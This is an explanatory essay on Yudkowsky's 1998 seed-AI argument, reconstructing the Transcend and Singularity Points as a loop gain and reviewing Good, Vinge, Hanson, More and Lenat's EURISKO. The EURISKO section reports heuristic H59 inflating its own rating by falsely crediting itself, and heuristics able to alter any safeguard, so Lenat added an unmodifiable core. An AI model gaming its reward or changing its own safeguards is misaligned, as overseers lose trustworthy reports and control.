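# The Transcend Point and the Singularity Point: the self-improvement threshold in early seed-AI arguments

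## What was the seed-AI argument of the 1990s?

The Transcend Point and the Singularity Point are two thresholds in an argument about artificial intelligence that Eliezer Yudkowsky published online in September 1998. The argument concerns a "seed AI", which understands its own code and can rewrite it. Such a program could use its intelligence to improve its code, and each improvement would make it more intelligent and so better at making the next one. Yudkowsky thought that past a certain level, the Transcend Point, each gain would be large enough to sustain this process on the AI's existing computers. Later, at the Singularity Point, the AI would also be able to increase its computing power, for instance by designing better chips, which would contribute to further improvement. He left open whether the process would then continue forever, reach infinity in a finite time, or stop somewhere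 far above human intelligence.

Yudkowsky was eighteen at the time and writing for a small circle of transhumanists, people who expect technology to change human nature and mostly look forward to it. He later disowned much of what he wrote in those years. Still, the argument was an early attempt to explain why an AI about as clever as a person wouldn't stay at that level, a question the two best-known writers on the subject had mostly skipped.

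### Good's explosion and Vinge's Singularity

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though most people date it to 1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design machines better than itself. An "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

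That is nearly the whole argument, and much of it rests on the word "unquestionably". Good gives a reason to think that the first machine could design a better one, but he doesn't say how much better, or whether the next machine after that would be harder to design. A long series of ever smaller improvements would satisfy his premises without producing an explosion. Few people tried to fill this gap. Half a century after Good, Yudkowsky wrote in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that there had still been very little attempt to treat the thesis formally.

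Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the idea its popular name. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four ways it might come about: AI, large computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He called the arrival of such an intelligence the Singularity, a point past which the old models of the world stop working. He didn't mean that any quantity becomes infinite, and in 1998 he admitted that the word's suggestion of infinity was probably its greatest weakness.

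Vinge's essay addresses the step from human-level to superhuman AI in one parenthetical sentence. If people can build a machine equal to a human, he wrote, there is "little doubt" that they can build a more intelligent one shortly afterwards. He supported the idea of a fast transition with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection is slow because it tests designs in the real world. Humans can run through a "what if" in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected machines that run simulations faster still to bring a similar jump.

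But this analogy is mostly about speed, and Vinge didn't think speed was enough. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind running faster, from "strong superhumanity", a different sort of mind. He pointed out that a dog's mind running at enormous speed might never arrive at a single human insight. He thought people should picture the strong kind when they imagine life after the Singularity, and the analogy gives little reason to expect that kind to follow quickly.

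### The discussion of 1998

Robin Hanson, an economist then working on health policy at Berkeley, wanted Vinge's ideas examined properly. On 17 August he announced a discussion of them in Hanson (1998), *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*. He had asked 34 people for comments of up to 1,500 words on Vinge's writings, and thirteen had sent one. Vinge would answer them, and an open discussion would follow on the Extropians mailing list, the main meeting place of a transhumanist movement that Max More, a philosopher, had helped to found. The open discussion ran from 6 to 20 September. The event page, Hanson (1998), *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, lists everyone invited, including Marvin Minsky, Freeman Dyson and Good, none of whom was among the thirteen.

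Hanson questioned the timing on the second day. He wrote that most thoughtful people would grant that superhuman machines might appear and transform the world over the next billion years. Vinge expected the transformation to take a few years once the machines arrived. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, found no analysis supporting that expectation, only the evolutionary analogy slightly reworded. He paraphrased it as the claim that progress speeds up as the processors involved get faster, and he saw two problems with it. Progress had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while the human brain ran at the same speed, and processors had become vastly faster over the last century without much change in the growth of the world economy.

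Another list member, Hal Finney, answered that there might be a threshold, and that computers were still too weak to matter much. Hanson replied that even if total computing power was what mattered and it came to dominate the economy, growth at the then-current rate would mean a doubling about every two years. He wasn't sure this was fast enough for what Vinge had in mind. Hanson later included these exchanges in a selection of fifteen messages by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998).

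Vinge never supplied the missing step. More had granted human-level AI but doubted that superhuman AI would quickly follow. Vinge answered by describing a different possibility, in which machines never reach the human level because the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's. Each tenfold gain in hardware would then add the same fixed amount to software's effectiveness. He called this "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" and said explicitly that he wasn't asserting it. On the speed of the transition, he returned to the analogy. By 16 September he had reduced his position to two points: that superhuman intelligence was plausible after a few more years of technical progress, and that progress would then be harder to understand than before. Neither point was about speed. Hanson conceded defeat the same day, writing that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how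 fast things would go and wasn't willing to elaborate on or defend them.

On 11 September, Yudkowsky told Hanson that Vinge's statements needed a specific model with assumptions that people could challenge (quoted in Hanson 1998, *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*). Hanson answered that he would settle for a general agreement that Vinge had not supported his vision with a coherent analysis. In a further message under the same title, Yudkowsky (1998) replied that Vinge was busy, and that if Yudkowsky provided the coherent analysis himself, "that counts too". Hanson didn't really accept this, because he thought Yudkowsky's assumptions were too unusual to stand in for whatever Vinge had meant. Hanson seems to me to be right about the history, but his point is not an objection to Yudkowsky's analysis.

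### The two texts of 7 September

By then his analysis had been on the web for four days. On the evening of 7 September, a few hours after Hanson's complaint about timing, Yudkowsky (1998) announced in *Coding a Transhuman AI* what he called "a fairly massive tome", about half finished at 210 kilobytes. Its alternative titles included *The Art of Seed AIs* and *How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps*. (A capitalized "Power" is a superintelligent being, a term from Vinge's novels. Lowercase "power", the sense used below, means computing capacity.) The table of contents is that of a design document, with sections on modules for particular domains, memory, code that adapts itself and the AI's goals.

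Yudkowsky credited More with provoking it. He was answering More's doubt by listing every property of a seed AI that would affect how its intelligence grew when he realized that the list should be a separate page.

Yudkowsky (1998) answered More in the second text, *Singularity Analysis*, which he announced about an hour after the first. It is about 65 kilobytes long and draws conclusions from the longer work. The first of its four parts is about whether human-level AI implies superhuman AI, and both thresholds appear there. Two minutes after the announcement, he posted extracts from that part to the list as Yudkowsky (1998), *Human AI to superhuman (Re: Max More)*.

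### Power, efficiency and intelligence

Yudkowsky also claimed the term "seed AI" as his own. In the mailing-list exchange preserved in Yudkowsky (1999), *Re: seed AI*, he defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. Another list member replied that he had thought the term was a flashy name for artificial life, and Yudkowsky allowed that people in that field might have reinvented it with a different meaning. A seed AI in his sense doesn't have to start out as intelligent as a human, and he expected the decisive jump to begin below the human level.

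Yudkowsky used three quantities to describe how such a system would develop. Power is the computing capacity available to the AI. Efficiency is how much intelligence the AI gets out of a given amount of power. He suggested treating efficiency as a function that gives the intelligence achievable at each level of power, or the power needed for each level of intelligence. Intelligence is what power and efficiency together produce. He offered no unit or test for it. The argument depends on skill at programming, because that is the part of intelligence the AI can use to change its own code.

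A phone's route planner illustrates how power, intelligence and efficiency are related. Its power is the phone's processor. Its intelligence, to the extent that it has any, is how good a route it can find in the time the driver is willing to wait. Its efficiency is how good a route it finds per second of processor time. A new phone with a chip twice as fast raises the power. A better search method, such as one that ignores back streets in towns the driver will only pass on the motorway, raises the efficiency, and may let the old phone do as well as the new phone did with the original method.

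Written as equations, with I for intelligence, P for power and E for efficiency, the model is:

I = F(P, E)

E = G(I)

The first equation applies to the route planner and to any other program. The second applies only to a program that works on its own code. The more intelligent such a program is, the better it can make that code. Yudkowsky said that G rises with intelligence in a "non-obvious" way, but he gave no formula for either function, so the model shows which quantities affect which, but not by how much.

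There are two thresholds because power and efficiency grow differently. Yudkowsky assumed that in the short run the AI's power is constant or has a fixed ceiling, even if that ceiling is the entire Internet. Power rises slowly over months as the industry makes better chips, and sharply only once the AI is intelligent enough to advance the technology itself, through better circuit design or help with nanotechnology. Until then, the AI can make itself smarter only by improving its efficiency.

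### Three ways to improve a program

By 1998, people had been improving programs for decades without causing anything like an intelligence explosion, so it matters what kind of improvement Yudkowsky meant.

For the loop in Yudkowsky's argument, the route planner would have to be able to program, which no route planner can do, and to rewrite the parts of itself that do the programming. Each improvement would then change the parts that make the next one. Other ways of improving the planner don't create this loop. A software tool might tidy up the planner's code until it runs a third faster, but the tool would be no better at tidying than before, and a second pass would find little left to do. A team of engineers could release a better planner every year for a long time, but the pace would depend on the engineers, who don't get better at engineering when the planner finds better routes.

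Yudkowsky used letters to explain this distinction when Hanson objected that humans had long been improving themselves, and had done so gradually. Human evolution, wrote Yudkowsky (1998) in *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, is "A" being optimized by "B", while a seed AI is "C" being optimized by "C". Even if humans took control of their own genes, the improvement would be indirect, because A would be changing B, which in turn changes A. *Singularity Analysis* makes a similar point about the brain. Genes set up the process that wires it, and this process is a different and much simpler intelligence from the one a person thinks with.

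A compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for the processor, is an awkward in-between case because it can compile its own source code. If it is a good compiler, the result is a faster compiler. But the faster one produces the same output as the slower one, so repeating the process gains nothing. Here C does work on C, and the process still stops after one round. Yudkowsky was aware of this problem. He wrote that an AI that doesn't understand its own architecture can only "optimize optimizers", while one that does can write new abilities for itself. His precedent was EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program for discovering new rules of thumb, which in Yudkowsky's account stalled because it couldn't program new domains. The argument therefore needs both a closed loop and large enough gains from each round.

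### How far the texts can be trusted

The argument appeared in essays on a personal website and messages to a mailing list, without an editor or reviewer. *Singularity Analysis* is subtitled *A Series of Educated Guesses*, and Yudkowsky attributed the "educated" part to the design in *Coding a Transhuman AI*. Nobody had built that design, and no experiment supported the argument. When Hanson asked where the conclusions came from, if not from analogy with other cases of growing intelligence, Yudkowsky answered, "I designed the thing", and said that he was reasoning from how he thought it would work. He said in the same message that he wasn't certain.

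*Singularity Analysis* survives in a slightly damaged mirror copy. Much of the first part can be checked against extracts in the list archive, and their wording on power, efficiency and intelligence matches the mirror's. But the extracts omit the paragraphs that define the Transcend Point and the Singularity Point, so the exact wording of those definitions comes from the mirror alone.

*Coding a Transhuman AI* is less well preserved, and no readable copy of the 1998 version has been found. In May 2000, Yudkowsky (2000), in *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, announced a later version. All that remains of the 1998 version is the announcement with its table of contents, the passages quoted in *Singularity Analysis*, and fragments in other people's messages. For instance, Broderick (1998), in *AI Prime Directive*, preserves the rule against giving an AI arbitrary or untruthful goals, which he thought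 "really silly". Print did little to preserve Yudkowsky's work either. A 2013 anthology reprinted comments from Hanson's collection as Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013), *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and the listed authors included More and Hanson but not Yudkowsky.

The loss of the longer text limits our understanding of the argument as well as its history. Yudkowsky warned readers of *Singularity Analysis* that his summaries might not convince them, and referred skeptics to the longer text for details. Where he relied on that text to supply his reasoning, often only the conclusion remains.

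## What are the Transcend Point and the Singularity Point?

Both thresholds concern the cycle from the previous section, in which a more intelligent AI makes its code more efficient, which in turn makes it more intelligent. How far the AI improves depends on how much each round adds compared with the one before.

### The four terms

A bottleneck is a level of intelligence at which more intelligence brings almost no gain in efficiency. Being a little smarter no longer helps the AI improve its code, so self-improvement stops. Yudkowsky wrote that this happens "when the slope of efficiency plotted against intelligence flattens out", and he called the slope de/di. He thought an AI might get through some bottlenecks by working more slowly. For example, it could search ten times as widely at a tenth of the speed, as if it had ten times the power. That might not work if the problem was deep in the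 program's architecture.

Almost three weeks later, in a letter to Hanson, Yudkowsky was more pessimistic about repeated attempts. He compared the AI to a climber on a ladder whose own arms grow longer with each new rung. A climber who still can't reach the next rung on the fourth try almost certainly won't reach it on the sixteenth, and will be stuck there until a human helps.

The Transcend Point is the point from which gains in intelligence sustain themselves through efficiency alone, with power fixed. Each gain in intelligence then raises efficiency enough to produce what Yudkowsky called "an equal or greater increment of intelligence". He immediately loosened this condition by adding "or at any rate an increment that sustains the reaction". (He guessed that the AI would reach this point when it understood its own architecture.)

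At the later Singularity Point, each gain in intelligence brings "an increase of efficiency and power", and the two together produce the next gain. The AI is now improving its hardware as well as its code.

Yudkowsky allowed that the reaction might die out after the Singularity Point, but only at "some level that is unimaginably far above human intelligence". If it stopped any lower, the supposed Singularity Point was really an Inflexion Point. In mathematics, an inflection point is where a curve changes from bending upwards to bending downwards, or the reverse. Nobody watching an AI begin to design its own chips could tell which of the two points it had reached, because they differ only in how far the growth goes afterwards.

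The wording of the two main definitions is fairly certain, because Hanson quoted both from Yudkowsky in his reply the next day, and his quotations match the damaged mirror copy word for word. The mirror is the only source for the sentences on bottlenecks and the Inflexion Point.

### The loop gain

Yudkowsky gave his definitions in words. The symbols below are a reconstruction, built on the two equations introduced earlier:

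I = F(P, E)

E = G(I)

These equations describe growth if the AI goes through them in turn. Its present intelligence determines how efficient its next version is, and that efficiency determines how intelligent the next version is. If the equations were solved simultaneously, they would only give a level of intelligence for a given amount of power, without any growth.

Suppose the AI becomes slightly more intelligent. Its efficiency rises by the size of this gain times the effect of intelligence on efficiency. Its intelligence then rises again, by the increase in efficiency times the effect of efficiency on intelligence. The second gain divided by the first is the loop gain:

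loop gain = (effect of E on I) × (effect of I on E) = ∂F/∂E × dG/dI

Here ∂F/∂E is the extra intelligence per unit of extra efficiency while power stays fixed, and dG/dI is the extra efficiency per unit of extra intelligence. With a loop gain of 0.9, an increase of 10 points leads to an increase of 9 in the next round. Under the strict definition, an AI is past the Transcend Point when its loop gain is at least 1.

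Yudkowsky's de/di is dG/dI, which is only one of the two factors in the loop gain. Suppose each point of intelligence adds two units of efficiency, so that de/di is 2. If each unit of efficiency adds 0.3 points of intelligence, the loop gain is 0.6 and the gains die away. If each unit adds 0.6 points, the loop gain is 1.2 and the gains grow, even though de/di is still 2. The value of de/di also depends on the unit of efficiency. In units a thousand times smaller, it would be 2,000, but the loop gain would not change.

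If de/di is zero, the product is zero whatever the other factor is. De/di is therefore a reasonable test for a bottleneck, which is how Yudkowsky first used it. But in the next paragraph he also attributed the Transcend Point to the "behavior of de/di", and de/di alone isn't enough to determine that point.

This looks more like loose notation than a mistake in the argument, since Yudkowsky's verbal definition follows the whole loop from intelligence to efficiency and back. He also knew that the loop could break in more than one place, because he wrote, when discussing the process that wires the human brain, that either the conversion of power into intelligence or the conversion of intelligence into efficiency might be flat. The route planner from the previous section shows how the step from efficiency back to intelligence can fail, since once it finds the best route every time, a more efficient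 search can't find a better one.

Power affects the loop gain even while it stays fixed. The simplest choice for F is multiplication, I = P × E, so each unit of efficiency adds P units of intelligence. If the slope of G stayed the same, an AI with a loop gain of 0.6 would then have a loop gain of 1.2 on twice as much hardware. This would explain why Yudkowsky thought that the Transcend Point "almost certainly requires a basic minimum of power", and that adjusting the power might create a bottleneck almost anywhere. It would also mean that the Transcend Point is not a particular level of intelligence, and that the same program could be past it on one machine and short of it on another.

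But this result depends on the choice of F. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models the whole process of AI research, including the people, and uses a ratio closely related to the loop gain. The ratio compares how much a small gain in AI ability raises the productivity of later research with how quickly further progress gets harder. The process amplifies gains when the ratio is above 1 and damps them when it is below 1. In the simplest version of this model, extra computing power speeds up progress without changing the ratio, because it speeds up the feedback and the exhaustion of easy ideas equally. Yudkowsky's remark about minimum power is plausible, but it doesn't follow from his definitions alone.

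### Four constant loop gains

Suppose a seed AI gains 10 points of intelligence in its first round, and the loop gain is the same in every later round. The table gives the total gained so far, including the first 10 points.

| Loop gain | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.4 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 41.0 | 65.1 | 99.5 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 500 | no limit |
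| 1.1 | 61.1 | 159.4 | 11,639 | no limit |

For a constant loop gain g below 1, the AI's total gain approaches, without reaching, the first gain divided by (1 − g). That limit is 10/0.5 = 20 in the first row and 10/0.1 = 100 in the second. At a loop gain of exactly 1, the AI gains 10 points every round indefinitely. The gains grow from round to round only if the loop gain is above 1.

The last three rows are quite close together after five rounds. Someone who saw one AI with a loop gain of 0.9 reach 41 points and another with a loop gain of 1.1 reach 61 might well think both were improving in the same way at slightly different speeds. A loop gain below 1 can also produce a large total. At 0.99, the AI would gain 1,000 points before it stopped.

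The loop gain measures only the part of the new gain that the old gain caused, so it also differs from the ratio of one year's progress to the last year's. If engineers add 10 points to a program every year without any help from it, that ratio is 1 and the loop gain is 0. Burtsev therefore treats rapid progress as neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that AI development has crossed the threshold. Plenty of money and staff can produce fast progress below the threshold, and growth just above it may be too slow to notice.

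### An increment that "sustains the reaction"

The looser half of the definition matters because gains can shrink in every round and still add up without limit. One example is ten times the harmonic series, with gains of 10, 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on. Each gain is smaller than the one before, so the AI fails the strict condition every time, but the total eventually passes any number. The loop gain is 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4, always below 1 but getting closer to it.

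The total improvement can stay limited even if the loop gain climbs towards 1. This happens with gains of 10, 10/4, 10/9, 10/16 and so on, whose total never exceeds about 16.4. When the loop gain can change from round to round, whether the total grows without limit depends on how quickly the gains shrink, and no fixed loop gain below 1 serves as the threshold.

Such an unlimited total would be of little use to an actual program. The harmonic gains need 12,367 rounds to add up to 100 points and more than 272 million to add up to 200. They would probably stop long before that, because code changes in discrete steps. Yudkowsky made this point about bottlenecks, where he wrote that the series of increments "sums to zero". That can't be literally true of positive gains, but he added that the process actually stops because it is quantized. If a gain had to be larger than 0.1 points to make another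 one possible, the harmonic gains would end after 100 rounds, with a total of about 52 points.

Yudkowsky probably had something more practical in mind. On 10 September, he told Hanson that he expected a "sudden snap of optimization" that would take the AI far above the human level, and that better technology for making computers would be possible after that. Two weeks later, he wrote that with constant power the gains presumably add up to a finite amount. If the amount is small, the AI has hit a bottleneck, and if it is large, there has been a "breakthrough". The important question for him was whether the AI would become clearly better than humans at everything, or intelligent enough to build "fast infrastructure", meaning technologies such as nanotechnology that could quickly produce enormous computing power.

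On this reading, the reaction past the Transcend Point only has to last until the AI can increase its own power. A constant loop gain of 0.99 would be enough if the Singularity Point were 900 points away, while the harmonic gains might not be enough even though their total has no limit. This seems the better interpretation, since it fits both his forecast of a snap that ends and his remark about a finite sum. But it leaves the Transcend Point without its own definition, because whether an AI has passed it depends on how far away the Singularity Point is.

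### The second loop

The Singularity Point needs one more equation in the reconstruction, P = H(I), because power now depends on intelligence too. A small gain in intelligence then comes back by two routes, and their effects add:

total loop gain = (effect of E on I × effect of I on E) + (effect of P on I × effect of I on P)

The second term is zero until the AI can improve on the hardware it would otherwise have had. In *Fwd: AI big wins*, a letter to Hanson that he forwarded to the list on 1 October, Yudkowsky (1998) noted that an AI of low intelligence might be able to design chips, but only "very slow and stupid" ones. Such chips add nothing while human designers can do better. Until the AI can outdo them, any growth in power from the chip industry would make the AI more intelligent, but that growth would not be part of the loop, since the AI's own gains wouldn't have caused it.

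Suppose the loop through efficiency has a gain of 0.7 and the loop through power has a gain of 0.5. Neither could sustain itself alone, but their total gain is 1.2. An AI could therefore sustain its growth through both loops without passing the Transcend Point, provided that people had first improved it enough to design better chips. Similarly, in Burtsev's model, several laboratories can each be below the threshold while the group is above it, because an improvement in one raises productivity in the others and some of the benefit returns to the first.

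Yudkowsky is therefore predicting that the Transcend Point comes first, since the definitions don't require that order. His wording allows for this, as he wrote that the efficiency reaction "is assumed to carry" the AI to the Singularity Point. He was also not entirely consistent about whether both loops are needed. The essay requires gains in both efficiency and power, but a list of assumptions he posted on 17 September requires only "self-sustaining increments of optimization or fast infrastructure".

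The two loops would run at different speeds. An AI can start using new code the same day, while new chips may take months to design and make. This delay slows growth but doesn't move the threshold, because every 10 points gained still lead to 12 more, 7 quickly and 5 later. Burtsev likewise finds that delayed feedback changes how fast gains are amplified but not whether they are.

### What is a point of intelligence, and how long is a round?

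The examples so far have used "points" of intelligence without defining them. Yudkowsky himself raised the question of whether intelligence is well-defined and answered "Of course not", because it consists of too many different things. He thought the best one could do was to measure a narrower ability, such as writing code, with particular programming tasks. He was happier with the other two quantities, power and "optimization", his word in these letters for efficiency.

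The loop gain has no unit, since intelligence is both the input and the output, but a point of intelligence has to mean the same thing at a high level as at a low one. If an AI goes from 10 points to 20, 30 and 40, its gains are equal and the loop gain is 1. Measured in doublings, the same AI gains 1, then 0.58, then 0.42. These gains are shrinking, so the AI meets the strict condition on the first scale but fails it on the second.

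The looser condition depends less on the choice of scale. If the AI continues like this forever, its total has no limit on either scale, but its score on a test with a maximum of 100% would still level off. Yudkowsky gave no reason to prefer one scale to another, so "equal or greater" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale.

Recent work often avoids the problem by modelling efficiency, which is much easier to measure. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this produces a model of an efficiency explosion and leaves the intelligence explosion itself unmodelled.

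The length of a round is unclear too. When Hanson pressed him, Yudkowsky defined an increment as everything an AI can achieve at a given level of power, optimization and intelligence, which might include thousands of separate improvements. He expected each model of AI either to use up its potential in a few hours at most or to slow down so much that the run would take centuries. Even a slow, line-by-line rewrite, which he called "a large jump in slow motion", would count as one increment if it needed no extra intelligence along the way.

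In another letter that he forwarded on 1 October, Yudkowsky (1998) suggested that a new round begins when a jump in the AI's intelligence lets it come up with a new list of ideas for improving itself. If it can't, the jump was too small and the AI has bottlenecked. This rule is usable when the jumps are distinct, but it works less well if the AI becomes a little smarter with every line it rewrites, because new ideas then arrive before it has finished with the old ones.

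The threshold doesn't depend much on how one counts rounds. If two rounds count as one, a constant loop gain of 0.9 becomes 0.81 and a constant loop gain of 1.1 becomes 1.21, so each stays on the same side of 1.

The speed of improvement, however, depends entirely on how long each round takes. At a loop gain of 1.1, the 50 rounds in the table would take about two days if each lasted an hour, and 25 years if each lasted six months. Yudkowsky's definitions don't specify a timescale, so an AI could pass the Transcend Point and then improve very slowly for decades. Ord calls the length of a round the "generation time" and considers it a neglected part of the subject.

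### From one threshold to the other

A loop gain above 1 describes the AI at one level of intelligence on one set of computers, and both factors in the product can change as the AI improves. It may run out of good ideas for making its code more efficient, or reach a level where greater efficiency adds little to its intelligence. In a message that Yudkowsky quoted on 25 September, Hanson pointed out that many functions bend neither consistently upwards nor consistently downwards. The definitions allow the loop gain to rise above 1, fall below it and perhaps rise again.

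Suppose an AI starts at 100 points and needs 200 to design better chips than people can. Its first gain is 10 points, and its loop gain is 1.1 for the next four rounds. It gains 10, 11, 12.1, 13.3 and 14.6 points and reaches about 161. If the loop gain then drops to 0.5 and stays there, the remaining gains are 7.3, 3.7, 1.8 and so on. These add up to less than 15, so the AI levels off just short of 176. It never reaches the Singularity Point, even though its loop gain was above 1 for four rounds.

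Now suppose the loop gain drops to 0.8 instead. This is below 1, so the gains still die away, but they are large enough to take the AI towards 220. It passes 200 on the way and starts improving its hardware. The two AIs had the same intelligence and the same loop gain until the fifth round. They diverged because their gains then shrank at different rates, which nobody could have learned by measuring the loop gain when it first exceeded 1.

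In one scenario in Burtsev's paper, the ratio likewise rises a little above 1 and drops below it again well before the AI reaches the level he labels artificial general intelligence. The brief period above 1 still gives development a lasting lead, and the AI reaches his superintelligence level after about 25 years, compared with 96 years in a version with no feedback. Even feedback too weak to ever cross the threshold shortens those 96 years by about 22 in his model. Burtsev chose the numbers for illustration, not as a forecast.

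## Where was the threshold expected to lie?

The definitions don't specify what abilities an AI would need to pass the Transcend Point. Yudkowsky guessed that it would have to understand its own architecture, the design that determines which parts a program has and how they work together. He described this as the major bottleneck on the road to AI, and expected an AI that got through it to "go all the way". But he called it "just a guess" that no further bottleneck lay beyond architecture, and allowed that an AI might get through and then stall again below the human level for lack of computing power.

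### Tuning old routines and inventing new ones

Suppose the route planner from earlier could program but didn't understand its own design. It could still make its search faster, for instance by storing the results of common journeys. But each speed-up would leave less waste to remove, and the planner would still only search a map. To avoid traffic jams, it would have to work out that nothing in its design represents the time of day, invent a part that learns from past traffic, and connect that part to the search.

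As tuning of the first kind leaves less waste to remove, the loop gain falls towards zero. A new ability can raise it again, but only if it helps with programming. The ability to predict traffic, for example, wouldn't help. Yudkowsky guessed that an AI would pass the Transcend Point when it could give itself useful new abilities instead of depending on people to add them.

The line between tuning and inventing isn't sharp. Evolution produced the human brain through small changes, without any understanding, so a long enough series of adjustments can amount to a new design. Yudkowsky's historical evidence for a definite barrier was a single program, EURISKO.

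### What EURISKO could and couldn't change

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, conceived EURISKO in 1976 to fix a weakness in his earlier program AM. AM had rediscovered a good deal of elementary mathematics by modifying short pieces of code, but it couldn't find new heuristics, or rules of thumb, for the fields it opened up. EURISKO was supposed to find them, but Lenat and Brown wrote in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that this turned out to be much harder than anyone had realized.

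Lenat explained in his 1983 paper *EURISKO* that the program stored its heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so one heuristic could work on another. One heuristic, H12, had a test with several conditions joined by AND. Another was to generalize anything that had often worked, so EURISKO tried replacing the AND with OR. The new version met its test for relevance much more often but was no more useful. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including a permanent one against replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. This was real but modest self-improvement, because the program had learned something about how to change its own rules.

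EURISKO's best-known success was in a tournament game in which players design fleets of spaceships. Its fleet won the American championship in 1981, and a very different fleet won in 1982 after the organizers changed the rules. Lenat had never played before the first tournament. But he had typed in 146 concepts describing the game, and every morning he went through the night's results, deleting heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarding the ones he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and the program 40%.

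EURISKO did much worse at improving its own control code. Lenat had stored this code in a form the program could edit, hoping it would make improvements, but its changes always caused bugs. He attributed this partly to "an inadequate mastery of programming". EURISKO occasionally improved other parts of its code, for example by replacing one equality test with a faster one, but most such replacements were useless or harmful. It succeeded only where people had already divided the code into small pieces with a known purpose.

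One of EURISKO's heuristics, H59, rose almost to the highest possible rating by taking undeserved credit. Lenat eventually discovered that it was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture. Since the heuristics could change any safeguard he wrote, he had to add a small core of code that they could not modify.

All this fits fairly well with Yudkowsky's account, in which EURISKO could improve rules within a framework but couldn't program a new domain for itself. A partial exception is that for about every seven heuristics it found, EURISKO also found a new type of field for storing its knowledge, which was a small change to the framework.

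Lenat came to a different diagnosis. Learning happens at the edge of what one already knows, wrote Lenat (1989), in *When Will Machines Learn?*, so a program that knows very little learns slowly, and EURISKO knew only a tiny fraction of what a six-year-old knows. This is a threshold too, but one of knowledge. His next project, Cyc, relied on people to enter everyday facts by hand, and he expected that by about 1994 it would know enough to learn mostly on its own. That date passed without the change he expected. (Hanson soon used Lenat's later views against Yudkowsky.)

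Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, observed that AM had not led to a generation of automated super-mathematicians. By the time Hall published *Self-improving AI* (2007), attempts to build a program that could improve itself indefinitely had failed for half a century, and skeptics called the idea the "bootstrap fallacy". These failures are good evidence of a bottleneck, but they don't show whether it was architecture, knowledge or something else.

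### The AI Advantage

Yudkowsky thought an AI that got past the architectural barrier was unlikely to stop at human-level intelligence, because it would have what he called "the AI Advantage", the combination of conscious thought with fast, exact algorithms.

He gave the example of joining Garry Kasparov, then the world's leading chess player, to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten him in 1997. Kasparov could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square, and the computer would check a million moves in a fraction of a second. With closer integration, he wouldn't have to ask, because the dozen positions that came to mind would already be the most plausible ones five moves ahead.

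Three days later, Yudkowsky told another list member that he didn't expect an AI to do difficult things without mistakes, and that the advantage applied only to low-level tasks that have a complete procedure. He wrote that Deep Blue was stupid, but "stupid far faster than any human".

He also imagined giving the AI a "codic cortex", a sense for code like the part of the human brain that processes sight. A programmer who reads a function line by line has to work out what it does, and may overlook that it never checks whether a search for a customer's record came back empty. An AI with this sense would see the missing check as directly as a person sees the edge of a table. In a later message, *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky (2000) suggested building this perception by simulating each line on a hundred typical inputs and a thousand random ones. He stressed that the codic cortex only sees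 code, and that the rest of the mind has to decide what to write.

An AI with every human ability and these extras would be far better than people at programming, and so at improving itself. Yudkowsky therefore considered "human-equivalent" AI to be already well beyond human ability. But human programmers can also use computers to check a million cases. The AI's advantage over them depends on how much it helps to have the computer built into the mind instead of using it as a separate tool, and nobody had measured that.

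### More's objection

Max More had no doubt that human-level AI would arrive, but in the passage that Yudkowsky quotes, he wrote that "to move from this immediately to drastically superintelligent thinkers seems to me doubtful". More pointed out that people already have human-level intelligence, and that cognitive scientists hadn't used it to make themselves smarter. He saw no reason why an AI should do better. Speed alone wouldn't be enough, since a community of researchers can get the same benefit by dividing up the work.

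Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised, then gave a different argument for it that worried him more. All humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, which could be a coincidence or could mark a universal bottleneck. If it was a bottleneck, a good guess for where AIs would stop was "the same place as all the other sentients". His own "Algernon's Law" added to the worry. It holds that any simple change that would greatly increase human intelligence must have some larger disadvantage, because evolution would otherwise have made the change already.

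His main reply was that the human brain doesn't contain this loop, because the finished mind can't improve the process that wires it. If evolution hit a bottleneck, it was in the wiring process, which in his view could tune circuits but not invent new architectures. He added that large brains need a lot of energy. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so evolution stops enlarging it when the extra intelligence no longer justifies the extra food.

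This is a good answer to the idea of a universal bottleneck, because humans are a single species with nearly identical genes and would cluster at one level whether the next step up was easy or impossible. It is a weaker answer to what More wrote. More was talking about scientists, who do apply human intelligence to building better minds. An AI as good as one of its designers would face the same problem they had faced, and building it would presumably have taken many of them many years. It could go much faster only if it was a far better programmer than they were, or if many copies of it worked at once. More's objection therefore depends largely on how big the AI Advantage is.

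Yudkowsky wrote at least twice that More could be right. He also didn't know whether he could become superintelligent if he suddenly gained the ability to reprogram his own neurons, and thought he would probably cripple himself by accident first. EURISKO had much the same trouble with its control code.

### How much power would it need?

Skeptics usually granted that computers would become powerful enough but doubted that anyone would know how to program them. Yudkowsky instead asked how much computing power the first, clumsy seed AI would need.

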